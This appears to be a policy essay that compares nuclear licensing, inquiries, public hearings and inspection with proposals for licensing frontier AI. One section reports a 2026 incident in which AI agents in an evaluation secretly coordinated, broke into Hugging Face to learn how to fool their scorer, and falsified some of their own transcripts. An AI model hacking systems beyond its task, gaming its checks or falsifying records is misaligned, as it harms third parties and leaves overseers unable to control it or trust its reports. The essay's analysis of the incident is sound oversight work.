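In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI are technically and institutionally feasible. A licence is useful only if the agency can tell safe applicants from unsafe ones, and they doubt that the government has the measurements or the expert staff to do this for general-purpose models. If it cannot, a licence would reassure the public without protecting it, and the paperwork would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments.

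Hiring private evaluators, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would, helps with staffing but does much less about measurement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would still have to determine that every element of an evaluator's plan is adequate, which takes much the same knowledge as judging a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would do the testing, so the Act depends on the Commerce Department's evaluation centre getting the money to hire them.

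A licence could cover a developer's security and procedures without certifying that its models are safe. The select-agent programme checks a laboratory's rooms, locks, records and staff, but does not certify that its experiments are harmless. An AI regulator could already check who can copy a model's weights, whether the company reports incidents and whether someone can shut a model down in the middle of a task. Those checks would justify licensing developers well before anyone knew how to license a model, but not the MONITOR Act's approval of each release, which depends on measurements that Guha and colleagues say are missing.

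Officials still have to judge the risks of frontier models even if a licensing statute is rejected. In the summer of 2026, the administration decided against public access to two Anthropic models and later decided to allow public access to GPT-5.6. It had to compare risks using whatever tests it had, and developers had no published standard showing what would have changed its decisions.

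## Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

By the late 1970s the NRC had far better methods for evaluating reactors than anyone now has for evaluating AI models. It applied them to Three Mile Island 2, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and licensed the reactor to operate in February 1978. Thirteen months later about half of the reactor's core melted. It was the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, and much of what the NRC now requires of the people who run reactors dates from the years just after it.

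### The morning of 28 March 1979

In a reactor of this type, a closed loop of water carries heat away from the core. The water is under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The heat passes to a second loop, where water boils into steam that drives a turbine. The steam then condenses, and pumps return the water, known as feedwater, to be heated again.

At about 4 a.m. workers were trying to unclog a filter in the second loop when the feedwater pumps stopped. The mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry, called this malfunction extremely small and unimportant in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). The first loop could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. All this took about eight seconds, and the main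 safety systems had worked as designed.

Fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. Backup feedwater pumps started, but someone had left two valves shut, which blocked the water. An operator found them after eight minutes. The relief valve caused much worse trouble because it stuck open when it should have closed within seconds. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. But the light was wired to the electrical signal sent to the valve, so it went out whether or not the valve moved.

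Emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the first loop. Within a few minutes the operators cut the flow sharply. They had been trained never to let water fill the pressuriser, a tank that cushions the loop with a pocket of steam, and its gauge showed the level rising. But the loop was losing water through the open valve, while steam forming elsewhere pushed some of the remaining water up into the tank. No gauge showed the water level in the core, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes.

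After about 100 minutes the operators stopped the last main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were pumping steam as well as water. The water around the fuel then boiled down, and the exposed fuel overheated and began to melt. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a second valve behind the first one, which ended the leak, but they did not restore steady cooling until that evening. Investigators in 1979 underestimated the damage, and engineers learned how much of the core had melted only in the 1980s, when they could lower cameras into it.

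Some technicians understood within hours that water no longer covered the core. According to Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a member of Kemeny's commission, the company did not mention this to Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor when they met that afternoon. Two days later the state advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

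The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity. The commission estimated that between 2.4 and 13 million curies of radioactive gas escaped, mostly xenon, which the body barely absorbs. Only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, escaped. *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes the NRC's estimate that about 2 million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. A person at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem.

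According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, counts more than a dozen epidemiological studies and also reports no injuries or deaths. But in 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed data from a Columbia University study and argued that cancer had risen more where the plume passed. That would require far larger doses than monitor readings indicate, and the Columbia researchers rejected the conclusion.

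### What the licensing review had missed

The NRC's reviewers had concentrated on a few large accidents, especially the sudden break of one of the biggest pipes. They reasoned that a plant able to survive that could survive anything smaller. But automatic systems do nearly everything at first in a large break, while a small leak goes on for hours and gives confused operators time to make it worse.

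The NRC reserved its strictest review for equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve did not qualify because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve did not qualify because the relief valve was in front of it. A candidate for an operator's licence could fail the part of the exam on emergencies and still pass on the overall average. Longstreth and colleagues recall that the agency, like the AEC before it, sought to regulate "power plants not people".

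It had also largely taken the company's competence for granted. Kemeny's commission concluded that Metropolitan Edison lacked the knowledge and staff to run the plant properly. Babbitt thought his colleagues should have gone further. About 40 utilities were running reactors, and the NRC had assumed that any utility that wanted one could have one. He wanted the government to work out which companies were fit to hold a licence. This is a warning for anyone who would license AI developers as organisations, because the law already required reactor applicants to describe their technical qualifications, and the NRC still licensed a company that could not run its plant properly.

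The most damaging evidence came from Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open there. The pressuriser gauge rose there too, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. By luck, the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the reactor suffered no serious damage.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, asked in November 1977 whether the company should give its customers clearer instructions. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned that at full power the same mistake would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Another department had technical doubts about the proposed instructions, and nobody settled the matter before March 1979. In January 1978 an NRC official had also pointed out that operators might misread the gauge,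 but the agency did not alert the utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued his concerns about Davis-Besse for months, met two of the commissioners only six days before the accident.

The manufacturer and the regulator each had the relevant warning more than a year before the accident. The NRC required plants to report such events, but it had no office whose main job was to look for patterns in the reports.

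### Kemeny's inquiry

President Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident. His order excluded full-time executive branch officials. The twelve members included a union president, a journalism professor, a sociologist, the head of an environmental group and a woman who lived near the plant. Only a couple were nuclear specialists. Kemeny was president of Dartmouth College and had worked at Los Alamos as a young man.

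In May Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff grew to more than 60 people, some borrowed from NASA, and took over 150 depositions. The commissioners held 12 days of public hearings. Carter had given the commission six months from its first meeting, and it delivered its report at the end of October.

*Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported at the time that the commission blamed people more than equipment. The commission faulted the training, the procedures, the design of the control panels and the regulator, as well as the four men in the control room. It concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. The NRC was preoccupied with issuing licences, and some of its senior staff still had the AEC's promotional outlook five years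 after Congress had separated promotion from regulation. After years without a serious accident, people had also come to believe that the plants were safe enough.

The members disagreed on some points. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer, thought the report hid an important success: the containment had protected the public despite the operators' errors, and staff analyses indicated that it would have survived a full meltdown. Russell Peterson, an environmentalist, thought the commission suffered from the same complacency it criticised. The members also disagreed over whether to recommend halting new construction permits until the president and Congress had considered the report. Six voted for the proposal, four voted against and two abstained, which left it one vote short.

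### What Carter accepted and what he refused

The commission's boldest proposal was to replace the five-member NRC with an agency run by a single administrator, whom the president could dismiss. It also wanted a standing committee to oversee the regulator, proper schools for operators, and a programme through which the industry would set and police its own standards. New plants would be built far from cities, and a plant would need an approved emergency plan before it could run.

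Carter responded in December 1979 by giving the Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead on off-site emergency planning and setting up an oversight committee, which Babbitt later chaired. He refused to abolish the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a 1980 reorganisation plan gave its chairman more control over the staff and over emergencies. The advice about remote sites had little practical effect because utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

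A second inquiry agreed with Kemeny about the administrator. The NRC had hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to investigate its own part in the accident, with a staff drawn largely from the agency. That arrangement might have produced a gentle report. It did not. In January 1980 Rogovin described the NRC as less badly managed than not managed at all, and also recommended a single head. Rogovin was more alarming than Pigford about the accident too, calculating that substantial melting was perhaps an hour away when the operators closed the second valve. (The later discovery that half the core had already melted, inside a vessel that held, rather undercuts the calculation, though not the criticism of the agency.)

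The case for replacing the five commissioners with one administrator was that somebody would clearly be responsible, and the case against it was that a president could pressure one person more easily. The same choice is now open for AI, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act matched Kemeny's preference by giving one secretary the power to issue emergency orders. However, neither Kemeny nor Rogovin was dealing with an official who might use that power against a company the president disliked.

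### The pause, the action plan and the bill

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It then published an action plan based on both inquiries and its own staff's work. The NRC required control rooms to show directly whether a relief valve was open, and each shift to have an engineer available to advise the operators. Operators also got better simulators and new instructions that started from the symptoms, so they didn't have to identify the accident first. A new office studied operating events across the industry, and the NRC put more resident inspectors at plants. It also made workable emergency plans a condition of a licence, which later let a county on Long Island obstruct a finished plant by refusing to take part in emergency planning.

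Meeting the plan's requirements cost utilities tens of millions of dollars per reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Delays also raised costs for plants still under construction. Longstreth and colleagues compare two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The first went from construction permit to operating licence in six years, while the second took 13, from 1974 to 1987. The accident can explain only part of the longer wait, since five of those years had passed before it happened and construction costs were already rising.

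The NRC also became harsher, issuing eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the stream of orders and reports was distracting them from running the plants safely. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible because operators have limited attention, and too many competing signals had contributed to the problems in the control room in 1979.

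### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979, without waiting for the action plan, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a reactor joined. INPO sends teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, to watch each plant operate for a couple of weeks. The teams grade the plant and report to the company's chief executive. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done after the mishap at Davis-Besse.

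INPO cannot fine anyone or withdraw a licence. Much of its force came from embarrassment. At a closed annual meeting, its president went through the grades in front of the utilities' chief executives, who knew that another meltdown anywhere could ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Insurance added financial pressure. Three Mile Island's owner had carried $300 million of property insurance, far less than the damage cost, and the utilities built up mutual insurers that required INPO membership and considered its grades when setting premiums. If a utility ignored its peers, the NRC could step in.

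INPO keeps its findings confidential so that plants will be frank with it. When a group of nuclear critics sued for copies of INPO reports that the NRC held, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. The public therefore cannot check whether the grades are meaningful and has to trust INPO and the NRC.

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece of October 2026, argues that AI companies are also hostages of one another and should learn from the nuclear industry. Utilities feared the consequences of a neighbour's accident, which gave each of them a reason to restrain the others. But Bhardwaj also describes AI companies that feel compelled to follow when a rival pushes ahead recklessly, and that pressure discourages restraint. Utilities were mostly local monopolies and could lend another utility an engineer without losing business,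 whereas an AI developer that let a rival's staff watch its researchers for two weeks would reveal its next product. Insurance would be easier to copy, but the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property cover, and no licence imposes a similar duty on AI developers.

### Whether reactors became safer

Most indicators improved a great deal. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60% of the maximum possible to about 90%. A plant that runs that steadily is usually in good repair, and its operators have fewer emergencies in which they could make mistakes.

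It is harder to show that meltdowns became less likely. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979, and they have run for more than 4,000 since without another meltdown. This is limited evidence of a lower risk because it rests on a single accident. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance that the only accident fell so early in the record.

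It is also unclear what caused the improvement, because the NRC's rules, INPO's visits and ordinary experience all came at the same time. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners a new financial reason to keep their plants running, and larger companies bought many of the weaker plants. The best evidence that the reforms helped is that operators can now see whether the valve is open, and other plants are told when one sticks. Those changes address the causes of the accident. No one knows how much the hundreds of less specific requirements helped.

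### The Hugging Face break-in and METR's investigation

The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 tested how well agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that the 700 or so attackers came from this group. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

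This incident also began with a small mistake, because many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack lay outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Like the operators in 1979, they also misunderstood their situation, because they were trying to get past a check on their working that OpenAI had not switched on.

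The comparison fails in one important way, because AI agents can falsify the records that investigators rely on. Kemeny's staff had to worry about mistaken witnesses, but a stuck valve could not falsify the plant's recordings. About 7% of the agent transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications by the agents themselves, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The two investigations had very different terms:

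| | Kemeny Commission | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Order of the president | Agreement with OpenAI |
| People | 12 members and over 60 full-time staff | Three investigators |
| Time | Six months | Six days on site, spread over two and a half weeks |
| Evidence | Subpoenas and sworn testimony | What OpenAI chose to provide |
| Final text | The commission's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

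METR got a lot from this arrangement. It took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, whereas the Kemeny Commission took seven months. They stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. With so much material and so few people, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

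They could not investigate the company. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, response and repair plans, or how training had produced such behaviour. Carter, by contrast, ordered Kemeny to examine both the utility and the NRC's licensing and enforcement.

This matters most for the earlier warnings. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June a model had first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems. These events closely resemble the one at Davis-Besse in 1977. Kemeny's staff could question the people who wrote the old memos under oath and find out who had read them and why nothing happened. METR had no authority to ask who at OpenAI knew about the message boards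 in June, or what they did about it.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, did not need Metropolitan Edison to invite it back.

One LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree to this after serious incidents, the reader wanted the law to require it. METR has also called for deeper inquiries into the causes of such incidents, and thinks a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging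 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by an investigator in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last.

By early December 2026, California had sued OpenAI over the attack, but Congress had passed none of the bills that would regulate frontier developers. By contrast, eight months after Three Mile Island, the NRC had frozen new operating licences and was rewriting its requirements for every reactor in the country. The Kemeny report had no legal force, but it changed control-room practice because the NRC already licensed each plant and could add conditions to the licences. Congress could give an AI investigator subpoena power without requiring developers to hold licences, just as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes without licensing airlines. But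 the board's recommendations are not binding either, and it relies on the Federal Aviation Administration, which does certify airlines, to turn them into rules.

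## Shoreham and the public's right to a hearing

American law lets outsiders question the NRC's judgement of a reactor before it runs, whereas the Kemeny Commission could question its judgement of Three Mile Island only after the core had melted. These outsiders, called intervenors, are people, groups or local governments that the NRC has admitted as parties to a licensing case, with the right to present evidence and to appeal. The most famous is Suffolk County, New York, which fought the Shoreham reactor on Long Island through most of the 1980s. The reactor won its licence but never operated commercially.

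### How an outsider gets into a case

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected". According to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the agency has historically required such a person to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the licence could cause and the agency could prevent. In reactor cases, standing usually depends on distance. The NRC presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor have standing, since a serious accident could reach them.

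A petitioner also needs at least one admissible contention, a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. It must rest on facts or expert opinion, identify the disputed part of the application, and matter to a finding the NRC has to make. A contention that nuclear power is too dangerous would fail, but one that the application assumes residents can leave in five hours, when a traffic study attached to the petition shows nine, might succeed. A petitioner generally cannot use a contention to challenge the NRC's rules, so someone who thinks the rules are too weak has to petition the agency to change them.

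The licensing board that conducts the hearing first rules on standing and contentions, then hears evidence on the contentions it has admitted. The losing side can appeal to the five commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals (National Academies, *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, 2023). According to Gayed's investor newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026), the agency expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year. It expects to grant requests in about 60% of them, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

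### Calvert Cliffs and Vermont Yankee

Two court decisions in the 1970s set the limits of these hearings. When the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970, the AEC responded by telling its boards they could ignore environmental questions nobody had raised. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to weigh environmental harm itself at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to every licensing decision then pending.

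In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges may not impose procedures beyond those that Congress or the agency has chosen. It reversed the D.C. Circuit, which had faulted the AEC for making a rule on nuclear waste without letting opponents cross-examine the agency's witnesses. The Court also criticized intervenors who hinted at an issue without explaining why it mattered.

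Both rulings bear on how Congress would write an AI licence. If the statute left out a public hearing, *Vermont Yankee* would normally stop a court from adding one. And if the licence covered a data centre, *Calvert Cliffs* suggests that officials might also owe an environmental review of its power and water use, unless Congress exempted them. (In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on such reviews, so the duty would probably cause less delay now.)

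### Shoreham, from announcement to sale

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) named Shoreham as the site in April 1966, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. A reader recalled in a letter to Newsday that the original plan was for a plant costing $65 million to $75 million that would open by 1973. LILCO then enlarged the design from about 540 megawatts to 820. It also bought land for another plant at Lloyd Harbor, where residents organised against it and then contested Shoreham's construction permit too. Hearings on the permit began in 1970, and the AEC granted it in April 1973.

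Construction took until 1984. In February 1983, Suffolk's legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area. Six months later, in August, the crankshaft of one of the three emergency diesel generators broke during testing, and inspectors found cracks in the other two crankshafts. South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island’s Last Big Power Project* says the generator failures moved the county executive, Peter Cohalan, to withhold the county's help with evacuation, but this does not fit the dates.

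The vote mattered because the NRC's rules after Three Mile Island required a workable emergency plan for a licence. Within days the county asked the licensing board to end the case, and LILCO (1983) filed a brief against the motion. The NRC let the company proceed with its own plan, under which LILCO employees would direct traffic and warn the public. In 1985 a state court held that a private company had no authority to do police work, and the licensing board ruled that the plan could not be carried out.

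The NRC let the reactor run at low power from July 1985, after the D.C. Circuit refused to block the licence (ELR, *Cuomo v. NRC*, 1985). The NRC calculated that by its final shutdown in June 1987, the reactor had used about as much fuel as it would in two days at full power. Meanwhile, federal agencies scheduled an emergency drill for February 1986. The county made it a crime to play the part of its officials in the drill, but a federal judge blocked the law. Two years later, a licensing board found that the drill had exposed fundamental flaws in LILCO's plan.

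Instead, the agency changed the rule in October 1987, dropping the requirement that state and local governments take part in planning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant* reported in September 1988 that a board had accepted LILCO's "realism" argument that officials would cooperate in a real accident. The board also threw the county, the state and the town of Southampton out of the case for obstructing the exchange of evidence.

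By then Governor Mario Cuomo was negotiating to close the plant. A deal reached in May 1988 needed the legislature's approval and did not get it, and the parties signed another on 28 February 1989. The NRC granted the full-power licence seven weeks later, on 20 April, based on what Murley (1990), the head of its reactor office, described as thousands of hours of inspection. LILCO had already agreed not to use the licence until its shareholders voted on the deal, which they approved. Under the terms reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, the state would take the $5.5 billion plant for $1, and LILCO would get a decade of annual rate increases.

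### What the hearings caused

Hearings account for perhaps two and a half years at the start, between 1970 and 1973, and some of that time was due to the environmental review that *Calvert Cliffs* required. They added little to the eleven years of construction, because LILCO could keep building while lawyers argued over the operating licence. Bad management contributed more to the length of construction. In 1985 New York's utility regulator found that LILCO had spent about $1.4 billion imprudently, roughly a quarter of the final cost. Inflation, high interest rates and new safety requirements also raised the cost.

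Suffolk County's refusal to take part in emergency planning caused most of the delay after 1984. The county argued its case at the hearing and won there twice, but it could have withheld its police and buses without being a party, and the NRC would still have needed a workable emergency plan.

New York State was able to stop Shoreham because it controlled LILCO's rates and the company was close to bankruptcy. Massachusetts, whose border lies within ten miles of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, also refused to plan for an evacuation, but it did not control the rates of the company building that plant. Seabrook got its licence in 1990 and opened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* says Shoreham never ran largely because of local concern about emergency planning, which is right about the motive but leaves out the financial pressure that made LILCO give in.

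A licence condition that depends on another party's cooperation gives that party something close to a veto. If every licensed evaluator turned down an AI developer under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Congress would have to choose, as the NRC did in 1987, between leaving the developer unable to proceed and weakening the condition.

### Errors found and time lost

Intervenors have found real problems. At Byron, in Illinois, the Rockford League of Women Voters and another local group challenged the quality of construction. In January 1984 the licensing board refused an operating licence because it had no confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors. An appeal board reopened the case to hear more evidence, including the results of a large reinspection programme. The licensing board approved the plant that October, and the reactor opened with far better evidence that its contractors had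 done the work properly.

In a contested Florida case, St Lucie 2, the NRC's appeal judges asked what would happen if the plant lost all its alternating-current power. In 1980 they required the owner to prepare for such a loss, eight years before the NRC adopted a rule on it for every plant. The judges contributed more to this requirement than the residents who had brought the case, though there would have been no appeal without the residents.

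Refusals are very rare. Besides Byron, the clearest one for a power reactor came in 2012, when a board ruled against a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs because a French company owned the applicant outright, which the Atomic Energy Act forbids. The ruling did not concern safety. Applicants also fix weaknesses before a hearing to avoid losing, so the low refusal rate does not prove critics' claim that the hearings are only for show. The chief licensing judge argued in 1981 that staff and companies prepare more carefully when they expect hostile questions, but he was defending his own institution, and nobody has measured the effect.

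Hearings test the licence application, so they can also miss important evidence outside it. Intervenors contested the licence of Three Mile Island 2, and a dispute over the risk of an aircraft crashing into the plant was still going on when the accident happened. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had warnings about stuck relief valves in their files, but no intervenor knew to look there.

Longstreth and colleagues counted one contested case with a major intervention in 1966 and nine in 1970. Permits also took much longer over those years, but the AEC's shortage of staff would have slowed them even without the interventions.

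More recently, the NRC's model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but Gayed quotes the agency's admission that it took substantially longer in practice. Contested cases cost all participants, including the NRC, a combined $59.9 million a year, or about $4 million per case. That is small compared with the cost of a reactor, but a delay of a few months can cost the owner of a finished plant much more than the legal fees.

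Who loses from a delay depends on the licensing rules. The owner of Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, applied in 2007 to renew the reactors' licences, and the opposition lasted about a decade. That delay would have been ruinous for a new plant, but Indian Point's reactors kept running throughout because a licence stays in force while the NRC considers a timely application to renew it.

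### Narrower hearings since 2004

The AEC once believed that the law required formal, trial-like hearings in every case. The NRC abandoned that view in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004). In most reactor cases, automatic disclosure of documents replaced the parties' right to demand evidence from each other, and judges took over most questioning of witnesses. Citizens' groups sued, and the First Circuit upheld the rule later that year, finding that it still allowed cross-examination where a fair hearing required it.

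The latest changes mostly concern speed. In November 2025 the NRC rescinded some of its hearing rules with immediate effect, calling them inconsistent with statute or duplicative, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reports. A broader rule took effect on 3 December 2026 and sorts new cases into three tracks. The figures are from Gayed:

| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion after notice |
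|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Until now, the evidentiary hearing generally began only after NRC staff had finished their review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that it will now begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. This saves months, but intervenors may have to argue their case without the staff's finished safety evaluation, which is often their best independent source. The tests for standing and contentions stay the same, and the NRC dropped a proposal to make petitioners present more of their evidence up front.

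The mandatory hearing, which the NRC must hold for a new reactor even if nobody objects, changed more. It used to come near the end, to check whether the staff's review was adequate. In a June policy statement, the NRC (2026) said the law had never required such a check and moved the hearing to the start. TMIA, a local watchdog group, objected in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that a staff facilitator now runs the event and that it produces no findings. Longstreth and colleagues would abolish the mandatory hearing because they think it never helped the public take part. Both complaints seem fair, since the old hearing gave outsiders little chance to take part and the new one, though it lets them speak, no longer checks the staff's work.

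### Who could contest an AI licence

Nobody outside government and industry could have filed a contention against an AI model in 2026, because there was no public document to dispute. The testing framework that the June executive order called for remained secret. In October two Democratic senators demanded to know how much the industry had influenced it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information in early November. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. But that doesn't justify keeping secret the standard a model must meet, or who decides.

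If Congress copied section 189a's hearing right into an AI licensing law, standing would be the hardest part to transfer. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, not just within a 50-mile radius, and American courts usually turn away plaintiffs whose complaint everybody shares. Hugging Face could point to a concrete injury after July's break-in, but before it the company would have looked like any other potential target. Giving the regulator discretion to admit parties without standing would probably not help much. The NRC could find only two cases since 2004 in which a board had admitted a party this way. In one, the party turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other, the commissioners overturned the board's decision.

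Congress could instead name in the statute the parties entitled to a hearing. State attorneys general are an obvious choice, along with operators of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets of an AI-assisted attack. The statute should probably exclude rival developers, since they would gain from delay even if their objections had no merit. The NRC already turns away petitioners whose only interest is commercial competition.

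An admissible contention might argue that a developer's safety file does not support the finding that the law requires. The file might show that the model refused 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but all the test requests were single questions in English. The contention would attach an expert study showing that the refusals fail when a user spreads the same request over several conversations. This is specific enough for a judge to decide, but it assumes that outsiders can read the safety file and that the law defines the finding, and neither is true today.

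### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Reactor cases involve the same difficulty with secrets, which licensing boards usually handle with a protective order. The board lets an intervenor's lawyers and experts read confidential material if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, and it can close the hearing while they discuss the material. To read the most sensitive security information, they must also pass a background check and show that they need to know it. In a 1977 case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, an NRC appeal board held that intervenors could see relevant parts of the plant's security plan on such terms if they had a qualified expert to read them.

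Much of this would work for AI. An expert could test a model in a secure room without receiving its weights, and judges with clearances could read results about biological weapons in private. Under a protective order, a judge would settle disputes over what to withhold, whereas OpenAI could itself remove non-public information from METR's report.

Finding experts is a bigger problem, because people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer often work for its competitors or hope to. An AI researcher could quickly take a training method to a new employer, whereas an engineer who has seen a reactor vendor's calculations cannot build a rival plant within the year. Protective orders would need to restrict where experts work for a time afterwards, and many good experts would refuse those terms.

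### Whether AI licensing should have hearings

The better argument for hearings is that they make officials and companies answer opponents who want them to be wrong. Byron's owner and the NRC's staff both thought the plant was ready. A regulator that shares evaluators, vocabulary and former employees with a few AI companies will need such opposition at least as much. Hearings also produce a public record, which might persuade people that a decision to release a powerful model was honest. Shoreham is a reason not to expect too much of this, since the county trusted the NRC no more after years of hearings than before.

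The serious objection to hearings is delay. Even the expedited track takes about five months, longer than some models stay at the frontier, and organised opponents of AI could file challenges to every release. If Congress provided for hearings on each model, as it might under an approval system like the MONITOR Act's, developers would have another reason to keep their best models in-house.

A hearing on the developer's own licence every few years would fit better. Intervenors could challenge the developer's security, testing methods and rules for internal use while the company kept operating under its existing licence, as Indian Point did. For individual models, Congress could borrow the rule for reactor licence amendments, which can take effect while a hearing is pending if the NRC finds that they involve no significant hazard. The regulator would have to make the same finding about a new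 model, and it might not be able to do so for the most capable ones.

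## Davis-Besse and the resident inspectors

A hearing examines a licence application once, but the reactor can then run for sixty years as its parts wear out. During those years the NRC relies on inspection. It keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and since 2000 it has graded each reactor every three months under its Reactor Oversight Process. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the reactor's steel lid. NRC inspectors had been on site throughout, and the NRC had always given the plant its best grade.

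### How the NRC grades a reactor

Under the older system, the NRC rated each plant about every two years and put the worst on a Watch List. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* complains that the agency then did little except observe them. The Dresden plant in Illinois, for example, spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list.

The current process divides safety into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: the events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit it, and the barriers that hold in the radioactive material. The others are emergency planning, radiation doses to the public, doses to workers, and security.

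The NRC grades each area using performance indicators, which plant owners report every quarter, and its own inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted nearly 20 indicators. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns, and a plant loses its top grade if it has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation, about ten months. Every plant gets the same minimum programme of baseline inspections, and the NRC adds more if something goes wrong.

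Indicators and inspection findings both receive one of four colours. For a fault that could contribute to a meltdown, the colour depends on core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the fuel will overheat and suffer serious damage. Engineers list the events that could begin an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply by the chance that every safety system and operator meant to stop it will fail. They then calculate how much the fault added to the total. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2025) calls the result a risk-informed scale:

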